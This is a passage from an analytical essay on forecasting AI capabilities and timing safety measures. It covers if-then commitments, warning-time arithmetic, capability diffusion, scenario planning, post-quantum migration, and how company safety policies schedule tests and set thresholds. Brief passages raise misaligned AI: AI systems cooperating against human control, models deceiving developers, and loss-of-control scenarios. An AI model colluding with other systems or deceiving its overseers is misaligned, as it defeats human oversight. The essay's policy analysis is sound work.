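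Kahn and Wiener's list did worse. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate its 100 forecasts in 2002, and about 45% were rated accurate. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener had expected 90% to 95% to come true, which would make them very overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were correct. Albright, whom Kott and Perconti quote, explains that capabilities in those fields were already rising steadily and costs were already falling in 1967. If he is right, people have foreseen techniques most reliably where a trend already supported the forecast.

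Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that anyone can learn much from such exercises. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and researchers usually have nothing to compare the scores with. One of the best-rated items on the 1967 list was the pervasive use of computers in business. Without a poll from the time, it is hard to tell whether that was a remarkable insight or something most engineers would have said.

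### Choosing the hits afterwards

Most arguments Muehlhauser has seen about whether long-range forecasting is feasible rely on a few chosen examples, with each side listing the prescient or embarrassing forecasts that support its view.

A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose ten techniques turn out to matter, and experts had foreseen eight of them. A historian who looks only at these ten will conclude that experts foresee 80% of important techniques. But suppose the experts had also foreseen 72 techniques that never mattered. A planner who listened to them at the time would have had a list of 80 techniques, only eight of which (10%) would matter. Both figures are correct, but the planner can use only the second to decide what to do.

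Preparing separately for 80 techniques would exhaust almost any budget, and nine out of ten of the warnings would look like false alarms.

The same problem affects the 2021 scenario, which people still discuss largely because so much of it came true. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such stories and challenged critics to produce one of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair answer to someone who mocks his errors, but to find out how often the method works, someone would have to grade all the scenarios from that period, including the forgotten ones.

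Forecasters could reduce the problem by giving a probability for each of the four steps and naming an early result that would count against that step. For example, if a forecast assumes that models improve when they think for longer, a small experiment that finds no improvement should lower confidence in the forecast. Without such commitments, an undated forecast can hardly ever be shown to be wrong, so its author cannot build a record that officials would trust.

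A forecast that a method will work at some point also gives a finance ministry no reason to pay this year, because the ministry can postpone the spending every year without contradicting the forecast. Mosca's warning about quantum computers partly avoided this problem because organisations could count backwards from how long their records had to stay secret, but most AI dangers have no such figure.

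### Decisions that do not need a date

Some decisions depend on what may happen but hardly on when. For example, a legislator drafting a rule has to choose now what will trigger it. If she relies on a single measure, such as the computing power used in training, the rule will weaken as soon as developers find another way to add capability, as they did with reasoning models. She can add a second trigger based on what a system does in realistic tests. That makes the rule more complicated and may catch some harmless systems, but the choice is much the same whether the new method is two years away or ten.

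Goemans and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to what they call non-model gains, improvements that do not come from a better underlying model. Many company policies and laws rely on testing a model before release and fixing what the testers find. That works well only if the testers can discover most of what the model will be able to do in other people's hands. The paper describes three ways in which users can add to it:

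| Source of the gain | What users add | Who can use it | Can forecasters extend a trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | More computing power for each task | Anyone who can pay for it, including users of freely available models | Promising, because regular scaling patterns are emerging |
| Systems | Tools, elaborate instructions, or several models working together | People with some expertise, and then anyone who has the recipe | Less so, though experiments can measure the gains |
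| Assets | Restricted data, expertise or equipment | The few organisations that hold them, especially governments | Hardly, because even the present gain is difficult to measure |

The examples show why the source of a gain matters. With a new way of using inference compute, a small, openly available Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An attacker who can get enough ability from a model like that doesn't need to defeat the safeguards on a commercial one. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it for espionage. Restricted assets call for a different response, such as joint testing with national security agencies, because so few people have them. Earlier research found that specialised data can improve performance as much as increasing training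 compute a thousandfold would, so the potential gain is large.

Much of this describes gains that people are already getting. The paper comes closer to purely foreseeing a technique when it discusses continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its own parameters while people use it. In most current models the parameters stay fixed, partly because learning new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. If researchers overcome that problem, the results of tests done before release will soon be out of date because the model will have changed. A company can commit in its policy to retesting any model whose parameters have changed, even if it doesn't know when the breakthrough will come. If it never comes, the clause creates almost no extra work.

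Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what anyone can add to it. Many of the most impressive systems did use models at or near the frontier. They reply that as freely accessible models improve, more people will be able to cause serious harm, even if the best results still come from the frontier. They also consider the objection that new forms of oversight are premature and would spread resources thinly. They answer that if governments wait until testing before release has clearly failed, they will have nothing ready to replace it.

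That answer is convincing for a retesting clause, but much less so for monitoring misuse across cloud computing services, which the paper also discusses. Such monitoring faces serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles, and anyone asked to pay for it could reasonably want to know by what year it has to work.

Foreseeing the technique can help answer that question indirectly, by showing testers what to start measuring. Goemans and colleagues want researchers to track the gap between a model on its own and the same model with extra computing power and the best available tools. If testers begin now and the gap later starts to widen, forecasters will have data they can extrapolate to estimate a date.

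## The case for measuring and preparing instead of predicting

A government that trusts neither forecast dates nor lists of future techniques can still prepare. It can decide now what it will do if a model has a certain ability, test new models often, and act when it finds that ability. It doesn't need to know the date in advance, provided it tests early enough and responds quickly enough.

### If-then commitments

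Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, the developer of a model with capability X has to delay releasing it, or even developing it further, until protective measures Y are ready. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could eventually enforce them.

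In his main example, X is a capability threshold for advice on weapons, which he calls a tripwire capability. A model reaches this threshold if it could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a pathogen, with a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. He assumes the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

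Y has two parts. The developer must offer the model only in ways that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it.

People who expect this ability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same commitment, because the second group expects to pay for little more than the tests. This is an advantage over a plan built on dates. Projections from METR's data of when AI could do 160-hour tasks range from February 2027 to August 2028, but a commitment tied to that level would be the same whichever date proved right.

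Forecasts still matter for budgeting. Karnofsky expects companies to estimate when their models will reach a given capability and to plan hiring and security work around that estimate. He cites Anthropic, which had to expand several teams quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. A developer needs a fairly good forecast if it hopes to avoid a pause, though it can manage without one if it is willing to pause.

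Testers have almost no way to directly measure how much a model would help ordinary people make and release a biological weapon. The ideal experiment would give people a model and basic equipment, ask them to attempt the whole task, and compare them with a group that had no model. Testers can approximate this by having people work with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model and advise novices by text message, which shows where novices need the most help. In 2024, most testers used much cheaper tests, such as biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on those questions is unlikely to give good advice on weapons.

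The quick tests are informative only when a model fails them. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, and testers need the slow trials to find out. Testing therefore takes longest when models are getting close to the threshold. A trial that gave participants the full six months in Karnofsky's example would last more than twice as long as the gap between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which was less than three months.

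Karnofsky proposes a buffer in which the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, so nobody has to prove that it has crossed it. He also wants skilled testers to try hard to get each model's best performance, because better instructions or extra tools may bring out an ability that a simple test misses. But he thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out X completely.

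Choosing X also requires foresight about harm. Someone who read *What 2026 looks like* and wrote commitments in August 2021 would probably have set thresholds for propaganda but not for hacking. Karnofsky acknowledges that the most important dangers may be ones that nobody is discussing. His partial answer is that some measures, such as protecting model weights, help against many threats. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six capabilities that could deserve commitments. He thinks such commitments are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

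A company may also break its promise. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if models appeared to deceive their developers. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on the list, and no pause followed. The list is weak evidence, because its author wrote it knowing what had happened. But it points to a real difficulty with such promises, since an ability that seems alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time it arrives.

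Competition makes promises harder to keep. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a rival that made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. He now works on Anthropic's policy of this kind, according to Harvard's profile of him. Mengesha and colleagues note that any slowdown under the policy's current version depends on what rivals verifiably do.

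### Enough time after the alarm

The whole approach depends on the time from detection to harm being at least as long as the response takes.

Suppose testers examine the leading models every T months and need A months to run and interpret each round. If a model reaches the tripwire just after one round begins, nobody will know until T + A months later. Suppose also that the tripwire lies B months of progress below the dangerous level, and that harm begins S months after the first model reaches that level. In the worst case, the warning time is

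W = B + S − T − A.

Suppose tests run every three months, each round takes one month to complete (A), the buffer is six months, and harm follows the first dangerous model by six months (S). W is then eight months, which is ample for an emergency order but ten months too short for a safeguard that takes 18 months. If slow trials raise A to six months, W falls to three. A cautious planner who assumes that harm is possible as soon as the ability exists would set S to zero, which reduces W to two months even if each round takes only one month.

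Planners have to set the tripwire at a level of ability, so B still depends on a guess about the growth rate. If a new technique halves the doubling time, a six-month buffer shrinks to three months. But planners only have to guess the rate for the next few months, which is much easier than forecasting it several years ahead.

A developer can lengthen S for its own model by holding the model back. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An if-then commitment can therefore create the time it needs for a developer's own model, but not for another company's model or a stolen copy.

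### Before others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". They model how long it lasts by asking what a given amount of money can buy. If a developer spends i dollars on computing power for training, it gets a model with performance p:

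p = f(i)

Over time, chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computation. As a result, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new ability first, and by the time others reach it, the leaders have usually moved further ahead.

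Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If the same rate applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, a group with $10 million could match it after about 21 months, and a group with $1 million after about three and a half years. A safeguard that takes 18 months to prepare would be ready before the first group caught up if work on it began within about three months.

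But most people who want the ability don't have to train a model. If a developer publishes the weights, everyone has the ability at once, and nobody can take it back. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by months. In the worked example, a three-month lag gives a W of five months and a twelve-month lag gives 14, so the 18-month safeguard is late in both cases.

In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter called this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories sell security products and so benefit from urgency, but their estimate is consistent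 with how closely open models follow the leading ones.

The critical period may also begin before anyone notices. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after many people have access to the model. A few abilities may first appear outside large companies. The protein-structure program AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and similar specialised tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Testing only the most expensive models would miss these tools.

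How much defenders can do with the warning time depends on the danger. In computer security, they can use the leading models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped design. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would work even if the knowledge had already spread. These measures take time to set up, so the months before an ability spreads are less useful in biology unless governments have started early.

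### Would testers see it coming?

The formula assumes that testers can place a tripwire below the danger and catch models as they pass it. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about exactly this. Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting enough warning:

- Progress is continuous by default.
- Researchers can help to make it continuous by structuring their work properly.
- Without some continuous measure to observe, a case for costly precautions resembles a case for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow.

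The third is a good reason to want early warning but not a reason to expect it. The evidence on the first has been mixed since they spoke in April 2025. METR's time horizons rose through 2025 without a very large jump, but in 2026 the horizon for answering without written reasoning probably jumped years ahead of its trend.

Cotra worries mainly that outsiders won't see how capable AI systems have become. She imagines companies using their models mostly to speed up their own research, selling just enough products to keep investors interested, and then deploying a very general system in a world that has seen only much weaker ones. She thinks there is a good chance that this transition takes only a few years, too little time for a robust policy response. Narayanan thinks that models must learn much of what they need by doing real tasks inside real organisations, so the public will see each stage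 and the effects will unfold over decades.

He said he would significantly revise his expectations about speed if, by 2025 or 2026, a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that people wanted to use it. Assistants that carry out tasks for their users arrived in those years, which favours Cotra's view of how fast AI advances. Their arrival is weaker evidence about warning, because the public could watch these products improve.

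Narayanan and Cotra also disagreed about whether keeping an ability from spreading is always good. Narayanan argues that if weak models spread widely, people can build defenses and strengthen them as models improve, but if the first model to spread is very strong, they will face it without practice. Cotra replied that this assumes defenders win if they get enough practice, and that powerful AI systems might cooperate with one another against human control. Narayanan's argument works better for hacking, where defenders can learn from small attacks, than for pandemics, where even he thinks the world is in a terrible position.

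Cotra described a hypothetical trial in which students learn to make smallpox from an AI system. Narayanan's first choice in response would be to screen the materials more tightly. He could accept some form of pause in AI development if the evidence were compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause could do that only if open models were well behind the frontier, and a lag of a few months would leave little time for it to help. Cotra pointed out that a government that gets this result in 2027 may wish it had restricted open models in 2025. Narayanan wanted much more evidence before restricting anything, including evidence that advice from a model is what would-be attackers lack.

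Cotra and Narayanan agreed on one measure. Cotra described a system that would let outsiders see how much AI speeds up work inside the companies, and whether staff were letting it make procurement decisions or move large sums of money. Narayanan said such signs would be very strong evidence, and that looking for them was itself a way to make progress more continuous. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 was a step toward such a system.

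Narayanan would also like regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US defence research agency DARPA held until 2016. If attackers gained more than defenders as models improved, he would take that as a sign that there may be a capability level at which to slow down. Such a contest would measure the danger more directly than a benchmark score, which covers only one side.

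### Preparing without choosing a scenario

If the warning may last only a few months, planners can gain a great deal by responding faster. Mengesha and colleagues apply a set of methods called decision making under deep uncertainty, which planners use when experts can't agree on how likely different futures are. Planners look for measures that would help in many futures, rather than ranking the futures themselves. They then watch for agreed signs of change and revise the plan when those signs appear. Dutch flood planners and US defence planners already work this way. By contrast, Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those rated less likely than once in 100,000 years.

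The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: biological threats, cyber threats, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each class, the planners declare three yes-or-no questions in advance. For biology, they ask whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the ability, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. The planners then look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. This lets readers see where bias may lie, though it doesn't remove it. In an earlier set of 15 American planning scenarios, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners drew from the set.

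The planners then list what a government might need to be able to do. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. They rate each one against every scenario by asking:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government field it in time without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be, on a scale of 1 to 3?
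- How much harm would using it do to others, on a scale of 1 to 3?

Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and does no severe harm. A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

Suppose there are ten scenarios. Naming a lead agency in advance helps a little in all ten, at low cost. A legal power to shut down a model is decisive in three and useless in the rest. Under the no-regret rule, the lead agency scores 100% and the shutdown power scores 30%. Under the stricter rule, the lead agency scores zero and the shutdown power still scores 30%. Officials can disagree about which rule to use without repeating the ratings.

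Mengesha and colleagues tried this on 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. In the vast majority of cases, the raters judged that a government could not field the capability in time without preparing beforehand. The shortfall was largest for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%), and smaller for biology (38%) and cyber threats (36%), where existing institutions could provide some of the response. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government's whole response might fail if it lacked one of them.

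Members of the research team produced these figures, assuming a generally competent government rather than auditing a real one. Mengesha and colleagues treat the results as tentative and present them mainly to show how the method works. A full set of ratings would take 1,820 assessments, one for each of 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios. But the main finding is plausible without precise numbers, because few governments have had to contain a runaway model or compel a cloud provider to shut one down.

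The pilot's other prominent result is less convincing. Most decision rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top, which suggests that a government could act before settling how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules compared accept any capability that is at least partly effective, so their rankings were likely to be similar. The fifth accepts only decisive capabilities and gave very different results, with mobilising institutions qualifying in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%.

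Some of the recommended preparation is cheap. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check their contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. For expensive measures, the method's developers acknowledge that it identifies what a government should have but not when to pay for it. Governments still need a tripwire or a forecast to decide when to spend the money.

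### Encryption standards that were ready early

Post-quantum encryption shows how preparation and measurement can work together. The US standards agency NIST responded to the quantum threat Mosca described, which has no known date, by adopting new standards that rely on different mathematics. By 2026, organisations had begun to switch, but slowly. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), an executive order that year moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029.

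Another reason to hurry came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used an AI model to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. Neither attack affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check this attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. The other attack, on a reduced form of the common cipher AES, is much harder to verify. Results that outsiders can check quickly make better triggers, because officials have less reason to spend months doubting them.

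On 2 December, the National Security Agency called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. US agencies said the same day that the discoveries AI companies had reported affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching to those standards several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to switch critical systems sooner.

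These events suggest, though neither company draws this conclusion, that people used technique foresight to decide what to build and measurement to decide when to hurry. Designing and checking new standards takes years, and they must then be installed. Because the standards already existed, the warning had to cover only installation, which the two companies expect to finish in less than seven months. Had the same test results arrived before the standards existed, they would have been just as accurate but much less useful. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green making a similar point about timing in July, when he said that, with the switch already under way, there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes.

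Outsiders can't calculate how much warning time the tests gave, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The same warning is also more usable for some organizations than for others. A software company may be able to switch to quantum-resistant encryption in months, but *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, as Mosca had warned they could.

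Luck played a part too, because the weaknesses that AI found in the older systems happened not to carry over to the new standards, which cryptographers chose to resist quantum computers. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It poses no practical danger, but Otto reports that the company is now somewhat less confident in those standards over the long run. NIST still supports its standards and is considering a faster timetable for retiring the old ones (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*).

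In its advice, the National Security Agency allows for the new standards failing too, and treats the ability to replace an encryption method as at least as important as the method's strength. This kind of preparation suits planning under deep uncertainty, because an organisation that knows where it uses encryption and can change it quickly will need less warning, whichever method fails next.

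## What safety policies and evaluation schedules rely on

An AI company writing a safety policy has to decide which dangers to test for, how often to test, and which results will require action. The first decision depends on predicting harm, the second on an assumed rate of progress, and the third mainly on measurement. A policy that seems to depend only on tests can therefore fail because the company misjudged the dangers or the rate of progress.

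Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest safety policy to examine because the company publishes each version with a log of changes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI adds that such company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

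The table sorts the main clauses of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026), by what each clause depends on.

| Clause | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | Foresight about harm |
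| Timing | Full tests after a set gain in capability or six months | Risk Reports every three to six months | An assumed rate of progress |
| Trigger for most dangers | Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold | Anthropic judges that a model has passed the threshold | Measurement and judgement |
| Trigger for automated AI research | Two years' progress in one, observed or projected | A doubled rate of progress, observed or expected | A trend |
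| Preparation | Mostly tied to thresholds | Also tied to published goals with target dates | A schedule |

### Choosing the dangers

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. It chose which dangers to include after consulting specialists, forecasters and other companies. It monitored cyberattack capabilities but set no threshold or fixed safeguards for them. It left out persuasion because it did not think anyone understood that ability well enough.

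Other companies had much the same evidence but chose differently. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, but dropped it in April 2025 and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must also assess harmful manipulation. A capability test cannot settle these disagreements, which are about what people will do with AI. Predictions about this were also the weakest part of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

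Version 3.4 of the policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so network defenders cannot rely on its thresholds for a warning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

New techniques get even less attention. Version 2.2 asked testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving a model after its main training. Testers had to allow for the tools, further training and expert instructions that a realistic attacker might use. They also left some margin for improvements in the months after the test, although Anthropic acknowledged that these were very difficult to estimate. But testers did not have to account for surprising new methods, so the assurance held only if nobody found one.

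### How often to test

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required comprehensive testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. A fourfold gain means that a model performs as well as its predecessor would have with four times the computing power, so better algorithms count as well as more chips. Anthropic had no such measure for improvements made after training, so it used elapsed time instead.

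The two rules came to about the same interval. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used for training grew 4.2-fold a year and that algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient, which gives about 11.8-fold growth in effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 6.7 months.

The compute rule and the calendar rule would diverge if progress sped up. At twice the pace, a fourfold gain would take 3.4 months, so the compute rule would require tests twice as often, while the calendar rule would still require them every six months. A rule based on capability adjusts to the pace of progress if someone can measure the capability.

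The calendar rule originally set a three-month interval between rounds of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late and that the extra time had produced better tests. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. Frequent testing gives no warning if the tests miss an ability, but even good tests may find it months late if they are run only twice a year.

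The first policy also required a sixfold buffer of effective compute between the tested model and dangerous capabilities. At 11.8-fold growth a year, effective compute grows sixfold in under nine months, about half the time needed for a safeguard that takes 18 months. But Anthropic could not confidently say whether its models had the buffer, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish this. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and noted that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It replaced the buffer with a requirement that testers informally forecast how a model would perform by the next round of testing. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI.

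OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. At the growth rate Anthropic assumed, effective compute doubles in 3.4 months and increases sixfold in 8.7 months. Companies worried about similar dangers therefore chose compute intervals that differed by a factor of more than two and a half.

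Both companies later dropped these figures. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties testing mainly to the deployment of new or significantly changed systems. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests, meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round. If progress becomes too fast for the threshold to give enough warning, the company may test more often or move the threshold. This is sensible because the company keeps checking the rate of progress, but outsiders have no number to hold it to.

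### Reports run on a different schedule

Anthropic currently promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it may run tests far more often. Version 3.4 sets deadlines for publishing certain documents and has no equivalent of the old fourfold rule for tests. Risk Reports do not come out with each new model. Test results for a particular release appear in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety.

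The reporting interval still matters to anyone outside the company. The table shows how much time horizons would grow between reports at METR's version 1.1 doubling times and at twice the post-2023 pace.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.1-fold |
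| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 2.0-fold | 4.2-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 65.4 days (half the post-2023 figure) | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 9.6-fold |

The seven-month column is there because a Risk Report needs to cover only what was true up to 30 days before publication. If something changes just after that cutoff, and the next report comes six months after the last, the public may wait seven months to read about it.

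Anthropic has two rules to shorten the wait. It must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. In both cases, the timing depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what is significant.

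Outside review adds another delay. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, described the company's models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. The review was thorough and METR had access to private data, but at the post-2023 rate, time horizons would have grown 1.8-fold in those 113 days.

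For a safeguard that takes a long time to build, however, testing more often has a limited effect. Suppose the danger begins at 160-hour tasks and the doubling time is 130.8 days. If tests run every six months and the safeguard takes 18 months to build, the tripwire must be set 24 months of progress below the danger, at tasks of about 3.3 hours. Testing every three months raises it only to about 5.4 hours, roughly the level Claude Opus 4.5 had reached by November 2025. Cutting the build time from 18 months to nine would do more, raising the tripwire to about 14 hours even with tests every six months.

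### What counts as crossing

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This works like the buffer Karnofsky proposed, because doubt is enough to require the stronger safeguards.

For automated research, Anthropic had a checkpoint before the full threshold, which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By then, the company aimed to have met, or nearly met, a stronger security standard, and it would begin testing for the full threshold. The checkpoint was useful but imprecise, because going from two-hour to eight-hour tasks takes two doublings, or almost nine months at the post-2023 rate.

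By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend on that judgement alone.

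Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy, version 3.0. In a later version, 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be necessary. It says developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low, but acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

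Letting the company decide later what will count as evidence is more honest than naming a test that may be useless by the time it matters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in its review of the second report, noted that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. But deciding later weakens the if-then commitment, because people who disagree about the future can hardly agree on a trigger beforehand if they don't know what evidence will count.

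The stronger safeguards have also become less automatic. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay development if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise depends on a forecast about rivals, who have reason to hide their progress. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

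Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but argues that companies should make real sacrifices before they relax a rule. Anthropic has repeatedly reworded the policy's most ambitious threshold, which fits his view.

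### A doubled rate of progress

Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires that:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
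- automation of research or engineering is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power;
- progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute grows by a factor of g in a normal year, it must grow by g² in an accelerated year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at the doubled rate. Version 2.2 used the same logic with a faster baseline, so 35-fold annual growth became roughly 1,000-fold.

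The example also shows that the condition is hard to meet. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years of algorithmic progress. AI systems that can speed up research on algorithms but not data centre construction would therefore have to triple the pace of that research.

The threshold refers to progress in overall capabilities, which is easy to confuse with doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic changed the wording in April 2026 to make this clear. In July it made another change, so that a steady or slowing trend would not count even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasoned that other factors might keep offsetting the help from AI, in which case nobody should expect a runaway acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose,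 but a planner worried about how fast dangers will arrive may not care why the trend is steep. Anthropic made the July change a week before the date to which its August report applied. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Other companies have used similar triggers. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a critical level. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a much higher top level for self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. At five times the 2024 pace, 15 months' worth of progress would occur during three months of confirmation.

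### The slope test on Claude Mythos Preview

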